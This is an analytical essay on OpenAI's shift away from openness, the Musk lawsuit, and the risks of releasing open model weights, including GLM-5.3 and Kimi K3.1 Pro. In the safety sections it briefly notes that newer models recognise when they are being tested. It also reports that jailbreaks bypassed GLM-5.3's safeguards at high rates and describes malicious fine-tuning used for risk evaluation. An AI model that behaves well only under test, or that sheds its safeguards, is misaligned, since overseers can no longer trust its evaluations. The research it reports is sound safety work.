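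Critics focused on what outsiders could no longer check. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic said people can't tell where a model is likely to fail without knowing its training data. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car, which he wouldn't trust in snow if it had been trained without any. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right to make a business decision, but thought this one set a bad precedent.

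### Sutskever's explanation

The day after the announcement, The Verge published Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, an interview with Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist. He called both reasons in the report "self evident" but said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to build, he said, and many companies wanted to do the same thing. He expected safety to become a more salient reason as models became powerful enough for someone to cause great harm with them.

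Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, it made no sense to open-source it, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

This is a strange answer from the man who wrote the 2016 email. He already believed then that AGI would be extremely powerful and that OpenAI should become less open as AGI approached. He had thought of openness as a temporary policy, so ending it as planned didn't make it a mistake. He may have meant that OpenAI was wrong to commit publicly to openness, or that it should have closed sooner. Or he may have been giving a short answer to a reporter. Readers of the interview would have concluded that OpenAI had changed its mind, even though its research director had expected it to close all along.

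A month later, an interviewer at Stanford University asked Sutskever more bluntly whether OpenAI had closed because of safety or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he answered that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the main reason. "Right now, it is indeed in the competitive phase," he said, but safety would one day be the obvious reason. His example of a model too dangerous to release was one that could set up a biological laboratory by itself, from renting the space to hiring the technicians. He also said the best argument for openness was that it would prevent the few companies that build AI from having too much power.

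Vincent suggested that OpenAI might also have withheld details of its training data because disclosing them would make the company easier to sue. A language model's training data probably includes copyrighted work, and several companies that made image generators were already being sued over theirs. Sutskever said training data was "technology", and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of weights. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say for certain that its data contained no pirated material.

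### How the reasons changed

| Step | Misuse | Rivals | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | General "safety and security concerns" | Not given as a reason | Not given as a reason |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing | Not given as a reason | Not given as a reason |
| GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI could not withdraw weights after releasing them | Not given as a reason | Selling access would pay for OpenAI's work |
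| GPT-4, 2023 | "Safety implications", the lesser reason according to Sutskever | "Competitive landscape", the greater reason according to Sutskever | Not given separately |

OpenAI's stated reasons became more commercial as its models became more useful. In 2019 it cited only misuse. A year later it put revenue first among its reasons, and in 2023 its chief scientist said competition was a bigger reason than safety. The danger from misuse presumably grew over the same years, since GPT-4 could do much more than GPT-2, but OpenAI relied less on misuse as a reason.

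A lab that believes its rivals are careless has a safety reason to withhold its methods from them, even if it has no commercial one. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Altman hinted at this reason in the week of GPT-4's release, when he warned that other people wouldn't "put some of the safety limits that we put on" (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever, however, explained the competitive reason by saying that GPT-4 had been hard to build and that many companies wanted to copy it, which is how any company might justify a trade secret.

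### Whether safety was a cover for business

The charge that OpenAI used safety as a cover can mean that it hid its commercial motives, or that it cited safety when safety did not affect the decision.

OpenAI publicly acknowledged its commercial motives for closing GPT-3 and GPT-4. It gave money as its first reason for keeping GPT-3 behind an API, and it named competition before safety in the GPT-4 report. Its chief scientist also told two interviewers that competition mattered more than safety.

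The charge is also weak for GPT-2. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, and it released the full model that November, after Microsoft had invested, when it would have had more reason to protect a trade secret. A wish for publicity doesn't explain why OpenAI spent nine months working with outside researchers or released a tool for detecting GPT-2's text. OpenAI might still have wanted publicity, since it was about to set up its capped-profit company and look for investors, and calling a model too dangerous to release attracts press coverage.

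The Charter is harder to defend. When OpenAI's leaders wrote it in 2018, they knew they needed billions of dollars and had already tried to agree on a for-profit company, but they predicted only that safety and security would reduce publishing. Two years later, money was the first reason they gave for withholding GPT-3's weights. They may not have foreseen in 2018 that OpenAI would sell access to its models. Even so, anyone who relied on the Charter would have expected OpenAI to close when its research became dangerous, and by Sutskever's own account it closed before then.

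OpenAI's defenders can reply that its commercial and safety motives coincide. An API lets OpenAI both charge for requests and refuse dangerous ones, and a precaution can be sincere even if it is profitable. This is a good reply for withholding GPT-3's weights. It is less convincing for withholding GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, because a criminal could do nothing with those numbers, and the people who could use them were mostly competitors.

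The other defence is that OpenAI had planned to close since 2016, long before it had a product. The plan weakens the accusation that OpenAI abandoned a principle, and makes it unlikely that OpenAI invented its safety worries to please Microsoft, but it doesn't show that OpenAI closed for safety. In his email about the plan, Sutskever gave the growing danger of AI as the reason to close. In 2023 he said that OpenAI had closed for competitive reasons and that the danger would come later. By his own account, then, OpenAI closed before the reason in his email applied.

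A year after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's own tests supported Sutskever's ranking. In its 2024 comments to the US government, OpenAI wrote that open weights make safeguards easier to remove, but that this had "limited consequences" for the time being because even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky". It cited a study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat, which found no significant marginal risk, meaning little harm beyond what people could already do with other tools. By its own assessment, then, OpenAI was withholding the weights of models that were not very dangerous. Its caution could still have been reasonable, since it learned some of this only after the release and it caught government hackers using those same models.

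### What evidence would tell the motives apart

Either safety or sales could explain most of OpenAI's decisions. For instance, it has released the weights of Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with descriptions. These models could do little harm and were not flagship products, so a company that cared only about safety might have released them, and so might one that cared only about sales. Cases where the two motives favour different decisions would be better evidence.

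If OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's details only for safety, it could have published commercially valuable ones, such as the model's size or the sources of its training data, after checking that they wouldn't help anyone cause harm. Similarly, once people can download something more capable than GPT-3 elsewhere, releasing GPT-3 adds almost no danger, so a lab that closed it for safety has little reason to keep it closed.

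Whom a lab keeps its methods from is also evidence of its reasons for secrecy. A lab that fears carelessness can share its methods with careful people, including auditors, academics and perhaps a competitor with a good safety record, while a lab that fears competition will withhold them from that competitor most of all. OpenAI's plan to share GPT-4's technical details with outside advisers would be evidence of concern about safety if the advisers received enough information to judge the decision not to publish those details and could publish their opinion of it. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI's reasons were good but that individual companies shouldn't be making these decisions. She wanted independent organisations to examine the risks of particular models and help decide whether to release them.

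Timing also provides some evidence about whether safety or competition determines how open OpenAI is. A lab guided by safety should become more closed as its models get more dangerous, while one guided by competition should change its policy when its competitors change theirs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked the industry with a cheap and capable open model. At the end of that month Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), and later that year OpenAI released the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. AI had become more capable since 2023, when Sutskever predicted that everyone would soon see open-sourcing as unwise, yet OpenAI became more open after a competitor's open release. That fits the commercial explanation better,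 but it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI could also have concluded from its own tests that the particular model was safe to release.

A lab can also show that it cares about safety by accepting a loss. OpenAI waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it, which delayed any income from the model. If it spent most of that time on safety work, the delay would be good evidence that safety affected when it sold a model, though it wouldn't show that safety affected whether it published the details. Losing income by turning away customers would be similar evidence.

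The most direct evidence would be what OpenAI's leaders told one another when they made each decision. In an October 2022 email, for example, Altman discussed releasing a model to discourage new competitors. He evidently didn't think by then that a model as strong as GPT-3 was too dangerous to release, and the advantage he described was commercial. Messages from the spring of 2020, when OpenAI chose an API for GPT-3, or from the months before the GPT-4 report, would show whether anyone argued that publishing was dangerous and whether that argument changed the decision.

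## Whether OpenAI had promised to be open

If OpenAI closed for commercial reasons, it may have disappointed people, but it broke a promise only if it had promised to stay open. A lab that announces it publishes its code is stating a policy, which it can drop the next year. If the lab signs a contract with a university to publish its code for ten years, the university can sue if it stops early. Similarly, a donor who gives the lab $1 million specifically to write free software may be able to stop it from spending the money on software it sells.

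The contract and the gift are commitments because the lab has agreed to something definite and can't back out without someone else's consent. OpenAI's founding documents are weak on both counts, though they contain more than a policy.

### The certificate of incorporation

A certificate of incorporation creates a corporation and, for a charity, sets out its purposes. OpenAI filed its certificate in Delaware on 8 December 2015, the day Musk and Altman were trading drafts of the launch post. The nonprofit attached the full text to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's attorney general. The nonprofit amended the certificate in April 2020, according to a motion OpenAI (2025) filed in Musk's lawsuit.

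| | December 2015 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific purpose | To fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| Release of technology | OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | OpenAI "will seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable" |

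The 2015 clause went further than the launch post, in which OpenAI only encouraged its researchers to publish. The clause was about what the corporation itself would do, and "open source" already had an accepted meaning in software. It was also part of the charity's stated purposes, and the certificate "irrevocably dedicated" the corporation's property to those purposes.

But OpenAI worded the commitment carefully, writing in a single sentence that its technology "will benefit the public" and only that OpenAI "will seek to" open source it. A charity that promises to seek a cure for malaria breaks its word if it stops looking, but not if it fails to find one. OpenAI would clearly have broken its commitment only by giving up on open source altogether, and it hadn't done that by April 2020, having released the full version of GPT-2 five months earlier.

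"When applicable" is even vaguer, and OpenAI neither defined it nor named anyone to decide. It could mean whenever OpenAI has something it is able to release, or whenever the directors choose. The most natural reading is probably "whenever release would benefit the public", which fits the surrounding words and the exception for dangerous work that Altman was proposing privately that autumn. On that reading, danger would be a good reason to withhold a model, but fear of competitors would not, unless OpenAI could show that the money it earned by staying ahead also served the public. OpenAI later made roughly that argument to defend selling access to GPT-3.

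OpenAI's first deal with Microsoft is the hardest to reconcile with the clause. In July 2019, as part of its $1 billion investment, Microsoft got an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the deal in its *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The nonprofit, whose certificate committed it to seeking open source, signed the agreement alongside its new for-profit company, so it had itself agreed to the restriction. OpenAI could answer that the restriction covered one model for one year, and that the money funded the mission.

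After creating the for-profit company, OpenAI moved all its staff and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into it. The nonprofit, which had the open-source clause, then held almost none of the technology, although it still controlled the company that held it.

The 2020 wording removed the difficulty, because a company can distribute technology by selling access to it without making it open source. This is Sutskever's distinction between sharing the fruits and sharing the science, put into a legal document four years after his email. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 the next month and began selling access to the model the month after that. It may well have changed the certificate to prepare for these sales, but the only evidence is the timing.

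### Who could change the certificate

OpenAI's bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, gave its members the right to vote on any amendment to the certificate. The only members were the directors, who also elected future directors, so donors, researchers and the public had no vote of their own.

In August 2017 OpenAI's directors were Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, its president at the time. As a director, Musk was in a good position to ask for firmer wording, or for a rule that made the open-source clause harder to remove. He left the board in February 2018, two years before the clause changed.

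Altman had planned to require the board's consent before anyone released dangerous technology, but the bylaws contain no such rule and don't mention releasing technology at all. "When applicable" was the only exception OpenAI had put in its governing documents.

For a little over four years, OpenAI had a legal purpose to try to open-source its technology when this would help the public, though its directors could vote to remove it. This was more than a policy, but far less than a promise to stay open. Its founders had spoken more freely in public. Altman told Levy in 2015 that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, without the qualifiers "seek" and "when applicable" that appeared in the Delaware filing. Few people who relied on his remark would have read that filing. They had no legal claim, but they had some reason to feel let down.

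### The mission statements in the tax filings

American charities describe their mission in a tax return each year. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024. Willison points out that they have some legal weight, because the IRS can use them to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption.

In its 2016 tax return, OpenAI wrote that it was trying to build AI as part of a larger community and that "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It used almost the same words when it registered in California in August 2017, on a form that its president signed under penalty of perjury.

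This sounds more generous than it is. Sharing plans means telling people what a lab intends to build, and Bostrom treated that separately from sharing science or code. "Capabilities" could mean the systems themselves or only what they can do. Heron's lab could do what the sentence describes by publishing a timetable and some test results while keeping its code and weights secret. OpenAI had also written only that it wanted to share, not that it would.

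OpenAI dropped the sentence from its return for 2018, the year it warned in its Charter that it would publish less. In 2021 it also changed its stated goal from wanting to "help the world build safe AI technology" to developing and deploying safe AI itself. This edit matters almost as much for openness, because OpenAI would have to share some of its methods to help others build AI, but could share only the results if it built AI alone.

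By 2024 OpenAI had cut its mission statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The cut removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which was still in the 2023 tax filing, four years after OpenAI created a company to earn returns for investors. The mission statements are therefore an unreliable guide to what OpenAI was doing in any particular year.

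### Musk's two terms

Musk first sued in state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June, and sued again in federal court that August. He and xAI made 26 claims. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused him an injunction but offered an early trial of the central claims.

The case dealt with openness mainly through the claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. If a donor gives money for a specific charitable purpose, the recipient may have to use it for that purpose. Musk had given about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent. That was a little over a quarter of the $133.2 million that OpenAI received in donations between 2016 and 2020. He testified before the trial that he had given the money on two fundamental terms, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain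 a nonprofit.

He had also argued that OpenAI had a contract with him. The court dismissed his claim of an express contract, and in October 2025 he dropped his claim of an implied one, arguing instead that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself from his gifts.

OpenAI replied in its motion that nobody had recorded any such terms. Its tax returns and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts, and Musk had access to them and did not object. He had given the money through Y Combinator's charity and through donor-advised funds, which are accounts run by firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard. A donor to one of these funds gets an immediate tax deduction and can recommend where the money goes, but the fund owns it. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any right to control how a charity used the money.

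The bylaws support OpenAI's position because they gave the corporation "complete control and discretion" over its contributions unless the board resolved otherwise in a particular case. A written resolution accepting Musk's terms would have been strong evidence for him, and as a director he could have proposed one.

OpenAI also argued that the only restrictions Musk's lawyers could identify came from its own public documents, including the certificate, and that these gave Musk no special right because they apply to every gift a charity receives. This is a good argument against Musk, but it relies on court decisions holding that the purposes in a charity's founding document limit what it can do with its assets. If those decisions are right, the 2015 clause on openness did bind OpenAI while it lasted, but only someone entitled to enforce it could sue. That is normally a state's attorney general,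 and Musk had applied unsuccessfully to sue on California's behalf.

Outside court, OpenAI had argued since 2024 that Musk agreed to less openness when he answered "Yup" to Sutskever's email. The timing strengthens this argument, because according to the registration form, the nonprofit first received assets on 7 January 2016, five days after that reply. Musk therefore knew before the nonprofit had any money that its research director didn't think it had to share the science. He could still have expected years of openness, since Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was right for the time being. But it is hard to see how Musk could have made permanent open source a condition of his gifts without objecting to that email.

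### The ruling that sent the case to trial

OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to decide the case in its favour without a trial, and she refused on 15 January 2026. A judge considering such a request has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side. She found a genuine dispute over whether Musk had attached the two terms, and left the matter to a jury without finding that OpenAI had promised to be open.

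She did reject the idea that a term can't count if it matches what the charity already does. A gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust even though the hospital does research anyway, and she thought the same was true of a gift to an open-source nonprofit on condition that it stay open-source. She also held that Musk kept his right to sue even though he donated through an intermediary. She wrote that a ruling the other way would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Her summary of the 2015 certificate left out "when applicable", the words most useful to OpenAI, when it quoted the open-source clause.

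The most damaging evidence in her ruling is about the other term, nonprofit status. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had reassured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and that if they converted it three months later, "then it was a lie". The ruling quotes nothing comparable about open source, and Musk's fraud claim was only about the nonprofit structure. A reader could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's leaders misled Musk about staying a nonprofit and still doubt that they promised him openness.

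Musk testified that in 2017 he began to suspect his co-founders of wanting "a closed-source maximum-profit entity", but agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that "the fundamental mission of being a nonprofit open-source company continued". This is his own recollection, given while he was trying to win a lawsuit.

The other comes from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, and Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had "funded an open effort" to gather talent so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott wrote this six years before the lawsuit and had no reason to help Musk. His email shows that a well-informed outsider thought openness was part of what the donors were paying for, but he was guessing, so it doesn't show that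 OpenAI had promised them anything.

### The verdict

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The verdict form shows that they answered only the questions about time limits, so they did not decide whether the gifts had conditions. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and said that plenty of evidence supported it.

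California gives people three years to sue for fraud, starting when they discover the deception or should have discovered it. Musk sued in August 2024, so his fraud claim was too late if he should have known before August 2021. He said he had learned the full extent of OpenAI's conduct only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. His post calling the GPT-3 licence "the opposite of open" is the best public evidence that he cared about openness before he had a rival company. But he wrote it in September 2020, eleven months before the cut-off, so it could also be used to argue that he sued too late.

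The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had owed it to Musk or anyone else to be open. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026. If Musk won on the time limits, a court would presumably still have to consider what OpenAI had promised.

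It is also unclear how much a victory for Musk would have done for openness. He wanted up to $134 billion from the defendants and the removal of Altman and Brockman. He also wanted to end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI could have met all these demands without releasing any models. When Musk announced the appeal, he complained about people looting charities and said that OpenAI "was founded to benefit all of humanity". That is very close to the purpose OpenAI wrote into its certificate when it removed the words "open source".

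## The safety case for keeping weights closed

Whatever OpenAI promised, a promise to publish can't make a dangerous release safe. If a model could help somebody start an epidemic, its developer should keep the weights closed even if it once said it would share everything. The safety case for closed weights makes four claims:

- Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them.
- People who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
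- The developer can't see what people do with their copies.
- The model lets people do serious harm that they couldn't have done with the tools they already had.

Developers cannot reliably recall open weights, keep safeguards in place or monitor use, even when a model is too weak to hurt anyone. These problems all applied to GPT-2, yet OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. They would make a dangerous release hard to correct, but someone still has to show that a release is dangerous. That depends on how much more harm people could do with the particular model than without it, which researchers call its marginal risk.

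### Control after release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, measured how well the Chinese model GLM-5.2 resisted prompts meant to get around its refusals. It added that the result matters less than it seems, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards anyway. Refusals in an open model therefore mostly stop people who don't try very hard, but they are still worth having because some criminals are in that group.

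The UK's AI Security Institute warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reported. The risk persists because a model can become more dangerous after its release. People may find better ways to use it, or train it further, and the developer can't stop them.

Closed models' safeguards fail too, but the developer can notice the failure and fix it for every user at once. This advantage lasts only while the weights stay closed. A thief who stole Heron's weights would be as free to use them as someone who had downloaded an open model, while everyone trying to defend against Heron would have no copy to study.

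### How to measure marginal risk

The usual method comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). A foundation model is a large model, such as Heron, that people adapt to many uses. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the method's six steps.

The example below applies them to Heron, with invented figures. The lab is deciding whether to release Heron's weights and worries about a gang that breaks into hospitals' computers and demands money.

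| Step | What the lab finds |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A gang with modest skills attacks hospitals through software flaws that the hospitals haven't fixed |
| Analyse the risk without open models | Teams of similar skill, using ordinary hacking tools, break into 20 of 100 mock hospital networks |
| Analyse existing defences | The mock networks have the same updates, backups and alarms as real hospitals |
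| Look for evidence of marginal risk | Teams with the best open model already available break into 26 networks, and teams with Heron break into 30 |
| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | When the hospitals also use Heron, to find and fix their own flaws, the teams with Heron break into only 28 |
| State the uncertainty and assumptions | Real gangs may be better or worse than the teams, and somebody may later retrain Heron |

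A newspaper could truthfully report that criminals with Heron broke into 30% of hospitals. But they could have broken into 26% with a model already public, so releasing Heron adds four percentage points, or two if hospitals use it as well. Someone who wants to know whether open models in general are dangerous would compare 30% with 20% and get ten points. Kapoor and colleagues thought that many disagreements about open models came from differences like these. Earlier studies had covered different parts of the framework and made different assumptions.

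Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, concluded that research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives. Labs have to decide whether to release a model without this evidence, and its absence doesn't show that a release is safe. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued for caution with the most capable models and looked for other ways to get the benefits of open source.

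Judging releases by marginal risk also has a weakness, because each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose that after Heron's rivals have brought the gang's total to 26, five more labs release models one after another, and each model adds four break-ins. The gang now succeeds against 46 hospitals out of 100, although each lab can truthfully say it added only four.

An open model should be compared only with tools that criminals can really get. A closed model's developer can refuse requests and ban customers, so the model may be of much less use to a criminal than its test scores suggest. A lab that argues its open model is no better at hacking than a closed one people can already pay for may therefore understate the risk of releasing it.

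*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that a comparison on the day of release can't establish how much harm will follow. People may retrain the model later, and the latest models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring. It recommends triggers for further evaluation, which presumably means deciding in advance which changes would require the developer to test again.

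### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI released a language model with open weights in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, about six months after Altman said in January 2025 that the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness. Before the release, OpenAI's staff tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could.

OpenAI reasoned that malicious people could retrain the model, so a serious test had to include the changes such people might feasibly make. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could retrain the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, on OpenAI's own scale for dangerous abilities. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

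Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They call their approach malicious fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means further training a finished model. They trained one version, with web access, to be as capable as possible at biology tasks relevant to creating a threat. They trained another on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text. They then compared these versions with other open models and with closed ones.

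| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's scale for dangerous abilities | The retrained model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in hacking |
| OpenAI's closed model o3 | The retrained model did worse, and o3 was itself below High |
| Other open-weight models, in biology | The release might add slightly to what people could do, but another open model scored at or near gpt-oss on most tests |

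An internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model stayed below High. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release.

This was a much better test than OpenAI gave GPT-2 in 2019, when it released smaller versions and waited to see what people did with them. In 2025 the company assumed from the start that somebody would remove the safeguards, and it used its own experts and computers to act as the attacker. Few criminals could retrain a model as well as OpenAI can, so the results probably overstate what most attackers could have managed at the time.

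But the weights will still be available when training methods have improved, so even OpenAI's best attempt in 2025 doesn't set a permanent limit. Wallace and colleagues also covered only biology and hacking, and people can misuse a language model for other things, such as fraud. Their tests measured skill at set tasks, which is very different from carrying out a real attack. OpenAI sensibly did not release the retrained versions, but outsiders therefore have to take the central result on trust.

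The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than the comparison with other open models. People could use o3 only through OpenAI, which could watch for misuse, so an open model a little weaker than o3 might still have been more useful to a criminal. OpenAI's finding that both models were below its High threshold is better evidence, although OpenAI set that threshold itself.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to want a favourable result, since DeepSeek's open model had embarrassed the American labs. It also had little to lose by releasing a model weaker than the ones it sold. These incentives don't make the study wrong, but they do mean that OpenAI chose an easy case for openness, in which its safety findings and its business interests both favoured release.

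### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find security flaws. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards because it considered the model so capable.

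Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quoted one observer who believed that no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as the reason for such a delay. Selected partners got the model first, and Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. This resembles OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable news articles. Z.ai took only two weeks, even though its model could break into computers. Verification also works only on Z.ai's own servers, and Axios reported that the company admitted it couldn't control modified copies.

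Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September, a month after the weights came out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete working attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious people can do, though they accepted that it also helps defenders.

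Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview, announced about five months earlier, is the obvious comparison. It was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. According to figures in a post on a web-hosting company's blog (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

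By the standard of marginal risk, this is the best evidence yet for keeping some weights closed. Criminals couldn't legitimately get Mythos Preview, so its existence doesn't justify releasing a model almost as good. They could get older open models, but these seem to have been much weaker. In July, American and British government testers had tried Kimi K3, then the strongest open model in CAISI's hacking tests, on 41 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average.

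*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* uses this result to suggest that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. But the result was for Kimi K3, whose failure makes GLM-5.3 look like a larger step. Tests by the security company Irregular give a better reason for doubt. GLM-5.3 faced 13 simulated multi-stage attacks and completed only three of them even once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In other tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a problem for honest users and probably for criminals too.

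Lambert, who supports open models, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that Lambert took this as a reason not to ban open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence that the worst predictions were too pessimistic. But a month is a short time, and people who attack with a downloaded model leave no record with its developer, so investigators might not know which model was used. This difficulty of monitoring open models, which is part of the case against them, also makes that case hard to test.

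Anthropic sells a competing product and benefits if customers believe that GLM-5.3 is unsafe. It also presumably knew more about the techniques it tried and had prepared Claude for them. But CAISI, which has no competing product, had already assessed the model on 17 September and called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Irregular's results are consistent with that. Outsiders have therefore confirmed the claim about GLM-5.3's abilities, but the claim that it significantly helps criminals is still Anthropic's judgement.

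### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an attempt at a safer open model. It said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model wouldn't extend what freely available models could do. A model trained only to refuse still has the ability if someone gets past the refusal, but it can't easily use knowledge it never learned.

Moonshot tested the result on its own set of tasks, which involve exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported these scores:

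| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved 81% of them. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and careful reading of code, so a developer probably can't remove all hacking ability from a model it wants to sell to programmers. Knowledge of dangerous biological viruses may be easier to leave out, since most customers never need it.

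Moonshot followed the logic of marginal risk almost exactly, and on its figures that risk looks small because people could already download a DeepSeek model that scored higher. But its table shows how quickly the baseline for comparison can rise. Kimi K3 was the leading open model for hacking in government tests that summer and scored 33.3% on Moonshot's tasks. By October, a score of 81% was considered restrained.

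Moonshot said on its Kimi website that it made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 substantially more training. Anyone with K3's weights and enough skill and computing power could have tried to do the same without leaving anything out. A test of K3 on the day of its release would have missed most of what its weights could become, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warned. Someone could also try to teach K3.1 Pro what Moonshot removed. The removal is a real improvement because reversing it would take more work than getting past a refusal, but it wouldn't stop a government.

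Moonshot had reasons besides safety to look responsible. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused it of copying Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot was also giving up very little, since K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a general test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

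### The July letter

AI companies had started arguing publicly about open weights before GLM-5.3 appeared. On 24 July 2026, Microsoft and other companies published a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison counted 235 signatories and read the letter as an attempt to head off any US government move to ban or limit open-weight models on safety grounds. Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign, and Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

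Anthropic did not sign. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei published a statement on 27 July after people pressed him for one. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category. He wanted governments to keep powerful chips out of authoritarian hands, stop companies from copying models on an industrial scale, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

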